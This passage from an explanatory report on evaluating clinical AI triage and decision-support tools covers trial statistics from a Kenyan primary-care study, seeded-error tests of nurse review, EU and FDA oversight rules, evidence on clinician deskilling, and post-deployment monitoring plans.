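Before adjustment, treatment failures were slightly less common in the control arm, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, but the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. Michigan Public reported the adjusted result, a 23% decrease in treatment failures that wasn't statistically significant, while the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% in the control arm.

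The paper doesn't explain the reversal, but its table of patients suggests a likely cause, which is that the arms were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients were in the AI arm and 24 in the control arm. At Pipeline it was 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics where most patients were in the AI arm, perhaps because those patients are sicker, the raw comparison blames the tool for the clinic. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

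| | Control arm | AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 failures in 1,000 patients (4.0%) | 90 in 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 30 in 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both together | 70 in 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 in 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of its patients went to the clinic where failure is common.

Adjusting for differences between clinicians may also have contributed. The statistical model allows each clinician a different underlying failure rate, so a busy clinician with many failures has less effect on the adjusted result than on the raw count.

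The adjusted result is the better estimate, and the investigators used it for their main analysis. But it rests on 196 failures among 103 clinicians, fewer than two each on average, and a reader can't check it without the failures for each clinic and arm. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they aren't 14 independent confirmations, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. Penda had assigned half of the clinicians within each clinic in 2025. Doing the same in 2026 would probably have left less to adjust for.

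### A component test inside the trial

The investigators also had an expert panel review 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judge whether each alert was sound, whether the clinician had followed it, and whether the clinician's decision was justified. This is a component test inside an end-to-end evaluation, since the same cases show how good the advice was and what clinicians did with it.

The panel rated 918 alerts as safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 (4.2%) as somewhat or fully unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians did not follow 232 (23.2%), and the panel considered 716 of all 1,000 decisions (71.6%) unjustified. The paper prints the more detailed counts on a flow diagram, and only one arrangement of them fits these totals:

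| Panel's view of the alert | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Decisions the panel considered justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

Clinicians followed 25 of the 42 unsafe alerts at least in part. The catch rate was 40% if partial adoption counts as a miss and 79% if it counts as a catch. In Agweyu and colleagues' review of the earlier version, the rates were 42% and 78%, so the new design doesn't seem to have changed how often clinicians reject bad advice. With only 42 unsafe alerts, though, the true value of the 40% rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 56%.

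Clinicians showed some judgement, refusing 40% of the unsafe alerts but only 22% of the safe ones. The figure of 71.6% makes them look worse because in most of the decisions behind it, 487 of 716, they had partly followed the alert. For example, a clinician might have stopped an unnecessary antibiotic but not ordered the suggested blood test. She would have improved the patient's care, but less than the panel thought she should have.

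When a clinician ignores a sound alert, the patient usually gets the same care as without the tool, but following an unsafe alert can make the patient worse off. The 206 ignored alerts therefore mostly meant lost benefit, while the 25 unsafe alerts that clinicians at least partly followed could have caused added harm.

Reviewing only red alerts misses any problem that the tool didn't flag as red. The 2025 study is more useful here because its physicians rated visits regardless of alert colour. They found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose final treatment alert was red, 54% of those with yellow and 34% of those with green. Treatment errors were therefore less likely after a green alert, but a clinician who relaxes when she sees green would still miss many of them. Errors in the choice of tests occurred at a rate of about 30% whatever the colour.

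### How many patients a trial needs

The standard calculation for comparing two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, is:

**patients per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the tool has the assumed effect. For a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, the second bracket is 0.0344 and the squared difference is 0.000025, which gives about 10,800 patients per arm. The figures in the table also include the Penda trial's allowances for a design effect of 1.5 and a 10% loss of patients.

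| Fall to detect | Per arm, before allowances | Both arms, with allowances |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 7,700 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 36,000 |
| 0.4% to 0.3% | 55,000 | 182,000 |

The investigators had planned to detect a halving of treatment failure, as in the first row, with a somewhat larger target of 9,000 patients. That was a large effect to expect from a tool that clinicians may ignore. If the tool really cut failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, which is close to the adjusted estimate, a trial of this size had only about a one in three chance of a significant result.

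The last row roughly matches deaths and hospital admissions, which affected 0.4% of the control arm. Detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, according to the paper. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000, according to Michigan Public. The investigators decided not to extend their trial.

A hospital testing a triage tool could run a trial with fewer patients by measuring a more common outcome that the nurse's decision affects more directly, such as how long critically ill patients wait for a doctor. The trial would then show whether the tool speeds up their care, but the hospital would need other evidence that faster care saves lives.

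### What a null result says about rare harm

The Penda result is fairly reassuring about common harm. The investigators estimate that the tool's effect lies between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failure per 1,000 patients. If the tool had regularly made patients worse, the study would probably have detected it.

The trial is much weaker evidence about serious harm. Fourteen patients in the AI arm and 17 in the control arm died or were hospitalised. The confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have cut these events by more than half or nearly doubled them. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate stabilisation or referral, for whom bad advice might matter most.

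The reviewers attributed none of the serious events to the tool. Even if they were right every time, finding none among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 1,600. At Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year, that rate would mean some 250 patients seriously harmed. The real number may well be zero, but this trial can't distinguish zero from 250. Reviewers may also fail to recognise the tool's part in a death, for example if a green tick discouraged a clinician from looking further.

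The alert review suggests that harm from unsafe advice would be hard to detect. Suppose that 35% of visits in the AI arm set off a red alert, as happened towards the end of the 2025 study, and that the 1,000 reviewed alerts were typical. Clinicians would then have followed unsafe advice, at least in part, for about 40 patients. If one in ten of them were seriously harmed, the trial would contain four extra deaths or admissions. With 17 in the control arm, nobody could tell four extra events from chance, and the tool may have prevented as many in other patients.

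A hospital that wants a trial to demonstrate safety has to design it for that purpose. In a non-inferiority trial, investigators decide in advance how much extra harm they would tolerate, then enrol enough patients to rule out anything worse. The Penda investigators set no such limit, and they warn that finding no difference does not prove the two kinds of care are equally safe. For deaths caused by a triage tool, the tolerable increase would be so small that no single hospital could enrol enough patients. A hospital would have to look for dangerous errors directly, through stress tests and case reviews.

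## Deciding when component and whole-system results disagree

The results of a hospital's stress tests, seeded-error tests and trial may seem to contradict one another. For example, the triage tool might miss many heart attacks without chest pain in the stress test, while patients in the trial do no worse with the tool than without it. Both results can be correct, and the hospital still has to decide whether to keep the tool.

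### Checking that the results are comparable

Component and whole-system results sometimes disagree only because evaluators ran the two tests differently. Evaluators should first check that both tests used the same model version, reference standard and definition of under-triage. They should then reweight the stress-test results to match the hospital's usual mix of cases, which can greatly lower a high error rate.

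Evaluators also need to decide in advance what counts as a good result. A reasonable standard for the model alone is the error rate of unaided clinicians on the same cases. For the whole system, it is the harm patients suffer with the tool compared with the harm they would suffer without it.

Many results will be inconclusive. The results of the 2026 Kenyan trial, for example, were consistent with the tool halving deaths and hospital admissions or nearly doubling them. If a hospital counts "no significant difference" as a good result, tools will pass small trials most easily.

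### The four combinations

| Model alone | Whole system | Next test | Decision the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Stress test on rare, dangerous cases | Adopt the tool under the conditions tested |
| Good | Poor | Trace which correct outputs staff saw and acted on | Don't expand its use, and change the display, timing or training before the model |
| Poor | Good | Seeded-error test with the model's own worst errors | Use the tool only with the kind of review that was tested |
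| Poor | Poor | Comparison with unaided clinicians, class by class | Withdraw the tool if it makes care worse, and repair the model before trying again |

**When the model and the whole system both test well**, the most likely explanation is that the tool works. But both tests may have left out the same dangerous cases, or relied on a reference standard that the AI had influenced, as in the Taiwanese study of mouth lesions. A stress test on rare emergencies would address the first problem, and having a new panel set the reference standard without seeing the tool's output would address the second. If the results hold up, the hospital can adopt the tool in departments with patients and staffing similar to those in the tests.

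When the model performs well but the whole system does not, the benefit is being lost between the model's output and the patient. Clinicians may ignore good advice, as they did with 206 of the 918 valid alerts in the Kenyan trial. The advice may also arrive too late, or the nurse may enter the right triage level when no bed is free.

People using a public chatbot may leave out important details or misunderstand its answers. In *AI medical chatbots*, Salisbury (2026) contrasts ChatGPT's score of more than 95% on the US medical licensing exam with a study in which chatbots working with real people reached the right diagnosis in only 35% of cases. She compares the gap to drugs that work in a test tube but not in patients. The exam and the study used different questions, so part of the gap may come from the cases rather than the conversation.

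Clinician review sometimes makes results worse. Medical Economics reports the argument that once AI is reliably better than physicians at a task, adding a physician tends to worsen outcomes. Proponents cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 in medicine. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) likewise notes that AI alone can do better on complex medical reasoning than people with access to the same AI, but adds that the studies showing this don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice.

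To find out where the benefit is lost, evaluators can follow each correct output and record whether the nurse saw it, whether she entered that level and whether the department acted on it. Retraining the model would do little good, because its answers are already right. If most of the harm comes from nurses lowering correct levels, the hospital could let them raise a level freely but ask them to get a second opinion before lowering one. That would probably leave more patients over-triaged, so it would need its own test.

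When the model tests poorly but the whole system does well, clinicians may be catching the errors, or the errors may do little harm, as with most of the slides that the colon biopsy tool missed. The hospital may also have been lucky. If a dangerous presentation arrives four times a year on average, a three-month trial has a 37% chance of including none.

A seeded-error test helps separate these explanations. If nurses working at a realistic pace catch the model's worst errors, review probably explains the good result. If they miss most of them, the trial probably contained few such cases. Even if the nurses do well, the trial result supports using the tool only with that review in place. The hospital should test again before moving the tool to an online check-in page or having nurses look only at flagged patients.

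When the model and the whole system both perform poorly, the model probably fails on the same patients as the nurses, so their review catches few of its errors. The system may still be no worse than ordinary care, since nurses working without the model might have missed just as many patients. A faulty reference standard could also make both results look bad, so experts should recheck a sample of the cases.

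If care is worse with the tool than without it, the hospital should withdraw the tool. The developer should then improve the model, because adding reviewers who miss the same errors would help little. If care is about the same, the hospital could run the tool silently while the developer works on it.

### A model that misses more than the nurses but still helps

A poor result for the model and a good result for the whole system can both be correct. In an invented example, 400 of 10,000 arriving patients are emergencies. Nurses working alone under-triage 5% of these, or 20 patients. The model alone under-triages 10%, or 40, so it would rank well below the nurses in a component test.

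When the nurses work with the tool, they catch 70% of its 40 errors, which leaves 12. They also wrongly downgrade 1% of the 360 emergencies it got right, which adds 3.6. In total they miss 15.6 emergencies, or 4.4 fewer than without the tool.

The improvement comes from the patients the model gets right. Suppose the nurses, working alone, would have missed 8 of the 40 emergencies the model gets wrong and 12 of the 360 it gets right. With the tool, they miss 12 of the 40 and 3.6 of the 360. They therefore catch about eight more emergencies among the 360 but miss four more among the 40. So a tool that reduces the total number of missed emergencies can still harm patients whose emergencies the nurses would have recognised without it.

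The tool breaks even when the nurses miss as many emergencies with it as without it:

**40 × (1 − catch rate) + 3.6 = 20**

This gives a break-even catch rate of 59%, above which the tool reduces the number of missed emergencies.

Suppose the hospital plants 50 errors and its nurses catch 35. The measured catch rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. The hospital could therefore expect 11 to 21 missed emergencies with the tool, compared with 20 without it, so it can't tell from this test whether the tool helps. If the nurses catch 140 of 200 errors, the rate is the same, but the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%, or 13 to 18 missed emergencies. The hospital could then conclude that the tool helps, as long as the other figures are right.

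The other figures matter a great deal, though, especially the wrongful override rate:

| Wrongful override rate | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 59% |
| 2% | 68% |
| 3% | 77% |

Each percentage-point increase in the rate of wrongful overrides raises the break-even catch rate by nine percentage points, because the model gets nine emergencies right for every one it gets wrong. At an override rate of 2%, even 140 catches out of 200 would no longer be conclusive.

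A hospital therefore has to test many correct outputs as well as wrong ones. If nurses wrongly downgrade 2 of 200 correct outputs, the true rate could be from 0.3% to 3.6%. If they downgrade 20 of 2,000, the true rate is probably between 0.6% and 1.5%, and the break-even catch rate is no higher than about 64%.

The unaided baseline is uncertain too. If the hospital measured it on only 400 emergencies and the nurses missed 20, the true rate could be anywhere from 13 to 30 misses per 400. If it were 13, the nurses would need to catch 76% of the tool's errors.

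### What the example leaves out

The example treats every missed emergency as equally bad and applies one catch rate to all of them, so it can't show whether the 15.6 that remain are more dangerous than the original 20.

The example also leaves out the 9,600 patients who are not emergencies. If the tool led nurses to over-triage an extra 5% of them, 480 more patients would compete with the emergencies for early beds. The example counts late corrections as catches, but it does not include any benefit from faster triage.

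The confidence intervals are calculated as if every planted error were an independent test, but some nurses catch more errors than others. Suppose 20 nurses each see ten of the 200 errors, and the correlation between one nurse's results is 0.2. By the design-effect formula, the 200 errors would provide only as much information as about 71 independent ones. The lower end of the interval would fall to just under 59%, and the result would no longer settle the question.

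The nurses' catch rate could also fall in ordinary work, where the tool under-triages an emergency only once in every 250 arrivals, far less often than in any practical test. If the nurses catch 70% of these errors in the test but 55% on the ward, they will miss 21.6 emergencies with the tool, slightly more than without it.

### Should a safety claim count on the clinician?

The tool's developer might admit that its model misses one emergency in ten but still call the product safe because a nurse reviews every output. People disagree about whether a hospital or regulator should accept that claim.

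Supporters reply that the model never triages patients alone. If the hospital rejected the tool because its model misses twice as many emergencies as the nurses do, it would under-triage 4.4 more emergencies per 10,000 arrivals than it would with the tool. Requiring the model to be safe by itself would also hold it to a standard for standalone use, which nobody plans. Zivian Health, a vendor with an interest in the matter, adds that risk can't be an excuse for resisting AI when health care is already full of risk.

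Critics object that people usually assume review works without measuring it. In the *BMJ* in May 2026, Toro-Tobon and colleagues described an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule and judges it to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's assessment, the patient may receive needless and possibly harmful care. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool proves right, the delay harms the patient and the endocrinologist may be liable.

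This gives clinicians a reason to accept an output they think is wrong. In triage, the pressure would probably be stronger against lowering a patient's urgency than against raising it. A nurse who raises a patient from level 4 to level 2 takes little personal risk, but if she mistakenly lowers one from level 2 to level 4, she has overruled a warning. Hospitals should therefore expect nurses to correct over-triage less often than under-triage, and should measure the two separately.

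Toro-Tobon and colleagues also argue that this kind of oversight shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. Hardian Health, a consultancy, similarly describes review in *Clinician in the AI Loop* as a crutch that lets manufacturers pass their products' risks to users.

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argued more broadly against relying on human review. He examined 41 policy documents on public-sector algorithms, of which 20 restricted fully automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. He concluded that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most research contradicts this because people tend to follow bad advice and override good advice.

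Green also argues that these policies can themselves do harm by making a flawed algorithm seem safe and shifting blame to its users. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed the investigators. In the triage example, the nurse who confirmed level 4 would be the easiest person to blame, even if the hospital had given her ten seconds per patient.

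Green's evidence comes largely from courts, policing and experiments, and may not transfer fully to a hospital, where a nurse can check a patient directly, for example by feeling a pulse. A judge has no such way to check a prediction that a defendant will be arrested again. Green also mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he calls it an open empirical question how far better design could improve oversight.

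The best reply from those who would credit review is that a hospital can measure how well it works. A hospital whose nurses caught 140 of 200 planted errors has evidence of what review catches. Green would let an agency cite human oversight when justifying an algorithm if the agency showed evidence that the oversight works and the public could review and approve the justification, so the two sides disagree less than it first appears.

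Critics of whole-system testing can reasonably argue that a catch rate describes particular nurses during particular weeks, while repeated component tests of a fixed model give broadly the same results. HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026) summarises a viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, who argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval.

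Review also takes time, even when its effect has been measured. If checking takes an extra minute per patient, nurses spend 167 hours on 10,000 arrivals, or about six hours for each of the 28 under-triaged emergencies they catch. Green adds that even reliable review would make the people who chose the algorithm less accountable.

Some people would remove the reviewer. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an article by the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They argue that human review may come to worsen care as AI improves and physicians lose skills. EMARKETER also cites a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. Both sides stand to gain from the position they take. For the tool in the example, the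 case for removing the nurse is very weak, because the model alone would miss 40 emergencies.

On balance, a hospital should credit staff review in a safety claim, but only for the benefit it has measured. A cautious hospital would use the lower end of the interval (63% in the larger test), which still implies fewer missed emergencies than the baseline. The claim should state which staff did the reviewing, how long they had and which errors they missed. For errors that a nurse cannot notice, such as those in patients who look well and have normal vital signs, the developer should get no credit for her review and should have to fix the model.

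### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include systems for triaging emergency patients. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of a tool that prioritises patients in an emergency department. If the tool also counts as a medical device, its developer has to follow both the AI Act and the device rules.

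According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, under the draft guidelines, involving a human such as a nurse does not affect whether a system is high-risk, and high-risk systems must have human oversight. The guidelines are not binding.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's human oversight rule, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able, as appropriate, to understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Under the article, oversight is needed particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy, so it is hard to read the rule as permission to rely on human review in place of a sound model.

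Article 14 does not set a minimum catch rate or require anyone to measure one. The word "effectively" may imply a need for evidence, but Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that effective oversight remains difficult to define. They describe two ways to check compliance. An auditor could use a checklist covering items such as staff training and a stop button. Or researchers could watch staff oversee the system for a set period and record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly, which amounts to measuring the catch rate.

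A hospital could pass the checklist even if its nurses catch almost none of the AI tool's errors. An experiment would reveal this, but Langer and colleagues warn that experiments need expertise and money, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat them. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives unclear results. For triage, where a missed error can kill a patient, a hospital would be wise to run the experiment without waiting for an unclear checklist result.

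The AI Act's wording on automation bias is even weaker. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, note that the Act's requirement for providers to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce. They add that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A nurse who knows about automation bias may still rely too much on a tool when eight patients are waiting.

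None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late:

| Type of high-risk system | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Systems for uses listed in the Act, including emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems that are high-risk under product law, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
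| Systems on the market before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Systems intended for use by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, even without a design change |

A triage tool can fall into both of the first two groups, so its developer should probably plan for December 2027. The duties might not apply to a tool that a private hospital already uses, as long as its design stays much the same.

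The rules for devices may change again. The regulation lets the Commission limit particular duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, describes a further proposal to handle AI requirements within ordinary device approval. That proposal was still under discussion in September, when Germany's association of technical inspection bodies warned against removing medical devices from the AI Act (*EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR*, 2026).

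### What the FDA's guidance requires

The FDA's January 2026 guidance addresses the prior question of whether software for clinicians counts as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the guidance replaces a 2022 version and interprets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. Software that meets all four is not a device.

Broadly, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them. This last criterion, as worded in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, concerns the software's intended purpose. A developer can meet it by showing the reasons for a recommendation, without measuring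 whether anyone reads them or catches an error.

Lawyers and consultants disagree about how the guidance treats urgent decisions. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* says the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and time-critical decisions, so more software can now avoid device status. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* says it is a misreading to think urgent uses are now exempt, because the FDA moved the point to the criterion on independent review. It cites the guidance's example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours, which remains a device. *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, from the law firm AGG, also concludes that software for time-critical decisions is still regulated.

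The second reading is more convincing because it rests on an example in the guidance. A triage tool that predicts death or admission to intensive care would probably remain a device. It would be subject to the agency's other rules, and reviewers could ask for evidence about how clinicians use it. The four criteria themselves don't require a catch rate.

The American and European rules therefore treat the nurse's review differently. In the US, her ability to review a recommendation can help exclude less urgent software from device regulation, even if nobody has tested how well she does it. Under the EU's draft guidelines, her review doesn't change the tool's high-risk status. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance requires a measured catch rate, so a hospital that wants one will have to write it into the purchase contract or run the test itself.

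## Checking after deployment that review still works

If nurses catch 70% of the planted errors in the hospital's seeded-error test, the hospital can't assume that they will still catch 70% a year later.

### Why a measured catch rate expires

A software update can change the catch rate even if the nurses work as before. Suppose the tool makes 100 errors in a month. Nurses catch 90% of the 80 easy ones and 20% of the 20 hard ones, or 76 in all. The developer then fixes 70 of the easy errors. Nurses catch 13 of the remaining 30, so the catch rate falls from 76% to 43%. Patients are better off, because 17 errors get through instead of 24. But a hospital that still relied on the old catch rate would expect only about 7 to get through.

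The hospital may not know that the model behind a tool has changed. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that a vendor's update to an underlying model creates a new version even if the product keeps its name. They are writing about AI models that grade other AI systems, but the same is true of a triage tool. The purchase contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice of every update.

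Staff turnover can change how many errors are caught, because reviewers differ so much. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found a small group of clinicians who barely edited their AI-drafted notes and another group who edited heavily. If half of the triage nurses catch 90% of errors and half catch 50%, the average catch rate is 70%. If half of the nurses who catch 90% leave and are replaced by nurses who catch 50%, the average drops to 60%.

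Nurses who stay may also become worse at catching errors. They may grow less watchful when errors are rare, and they may lose practice at judging patients for themselves.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence on lost practice comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some endoscopy systems use AI to mark suspected polyps on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

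Before they had the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The detection rate was 25.3% on days when the AI was on. A hospital that measured its unaided baseline only after launch would have concluded that the AI raised detection by about three points. But detection with the AI was about three points lower than in the months before launch, a difference that could be due to chance. A hospital needs to measure its unaided baseline before it switches a tool on.

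The fall may have had other causes. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, mainly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that the heavier workload may have left doctors tired or short of time. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

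Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the two groups of patients probably still differed in ways the adjustment didn't cover, and that nobody reported how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The two centres with the highest rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The loss, if real, did not extend to the most worrying growths, since the number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

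Two other studies found no clear decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed. The confidence interval for that change includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), detection without AI held steady over three years at a single centre, but doctors may have improved with experience in that time, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

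Pedersen and colleagues tested endoscopists after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if doctors look less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone. Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as hypothesis-generating, which seems right. An endoscopist who searches less carefully would probably miss more of the polyps that the AI fails to mark, but this is a guess, because none of the three studies measured how many of the AI's errors doctors caught.

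In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off. For triage, simulation is more practical because detecting a decline in live work would require turning the tool off for thousands of arrivals. Suppose nurses working alone normally under-triage 5% of emergencies. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, the hospital would need about 430 emergencies before the rise and 430 after it. If 4% of arrivals are emergencies, each period would need nearly 11,000 arrivals with the tool off.

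### What a falling override rate means

Most hospitals can easily count how often nurses change the level the tool assigns, but the count is hard to interpret because the override rate falls both when the model improves and when nurses stop checking. In the invented example below, nurses override 4.5% of levels at launch and 2.7% a year later, and the last two columns give two possible reasons for the drop.

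| Per 10,000 patients | At launch | A year later, better model | A year later, less attentive nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors | 500 | 250 | 500 |
| Errors the nurses correct | 350 | 175 | 175 |
| Correct levels they wrongly change | 95 | 98 | 95 |
| Override rate | 4.5% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Wrong final levels | 245 | 173 | 420 |

The hospital can tell a better model from less attentive nurses by having a panel review a random sample of the levels that nurses accepted. With the better model, about 0.8% of accepted levels are wrong, so the panel would find two or three errors in a sample of 300. With less attentive nurses, 3.3% are wrong, and the panel would find about ten.

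Two other checks help confirm why the override rate fell. Running the old and new versions of the model on the same recent cases shows whether the model has improved, and a new seeded-error test shows whether nurses still catch 70% of errors or only 35%. The hospital should also check whether its patients have changed, since a run of simple injuries would lower the rate even if the model and the nurses had not changed.

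*KnowBench* (2026) proposes measuring clinical AI by the share of its output that clinicians accept. This share may be a reasonable estimate of how much work the AI saves, which is what the benchmark is meant to measure, but it would also rise if clinicians stopped reading what they sign.

A high override rate doesn't prove that review works either. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians overseeing consultations saw a clinically significant reason to edit the note in 40% of instances. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited notes and found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care, so some of the edits may have reflected personal preference.

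### A monitoring plan

Each of the checks below covers errors that the others tend to miss.

| Check | What the hospital does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Random review | Draws cases by lot from those that nurses accepted or that no one flagged | How many errors get past everyone |
| Targeted review | Examines patients at special risk, such as those over 50 with jaw pain or breathlessness at level 4 or 5 | Whether known dangers are getting through |
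| Override review | Compares a sample of overrides with the reference standard | How many overrides were catches and how many were wrongful |
| Near-miss reports | Investigates errors that staff caught late or by luck | Where the pathway almost failed |
| Seeded errors | Repeats the pre-launch test, perhaps twice a year and after large staff changes | The current catch rate |
| Model retest | Runs every new version on old cases and fresh ones before release | Whether the model's errors have changed |

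Random review has to include cases where the nurse and the tool agreed, because both may have made the same error. The reviewers should not see the level either one chose.

Evaluators can turn each near-miss report into a new case for the stress test, but the rate of reports is not a good measure of how often errors occur. If reports double, errors may have become more common, or staff may have become more willing to report them.

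The hospital needs both old and recent cases for the retest. Old cases show whether a fault the developer had fixed has come back, and recent ones show how the tool handles this winter's patients or a new form in the records system.

The hospital should decide in advance what will make it act, such as a serious injury, the return of a known fault, or a catch rate below the break-even point. It should also name the person who can switch the tool off, and make sure nurses can run triage without it.

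### What 300 clean reviews can show

Suppose reviewers check 300 randomly chosen accepted cases and find no missed problem. As with the Finnish triage tool, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*, here 3/300, or 1%. Among 100,000 such cases, up to 1,000 could still contain a missed problem.

| Problems found | Cases reviewed | Upper limit | Possible problems in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
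| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% | 1,600 |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

These limits assume that reviewers recognise every problem they see. If they recognise only 80%, the limit of 1,000 rises to 1,250. The hospital could reach 3,000 reviews by combining ten months of 300 reviews each, but only if the tool, the staff and the patients stay much the same. If the tool had a major update in the sixth month, the hospital would have to start the count again.

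Reviewers should count the results of targeted reviews separately. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 patients are at special risk. Reviewers check 300 of them and find 15 missed problems, which suggests about 100 in that group. They also check 300 of the other 98,000 patients and find none, so that group could contain up to 980 missed problems. Combining the samples would give 15 in 600, or 2,500 in 100,000, which is far too high because half the reviewed patients came from a group that makes up 2% of all patients.

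To notice a deterioration sooner, the hospital can keep a running score called a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose 2% of reviewed cases normally contain a problem, and the hospital wants to know if that doubles. Each case with a problem adds 0.69 to the score (the logarithm of 4%/2%), and each clean case subtracts 0.02 (the logarithm of 96%/98% is about -0.02). The score never goes below zero, and the hospital investigates when it reaches 3, which takes at least five problems fairly close together. If the problem rate doubled, the score would reach 3 after roughly 300 reviews on average, or about six weeks at 50 reviews a week. There would be a false alarm every few thousand reviews.

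### Hyperscribe and the limits of voluntary feedback

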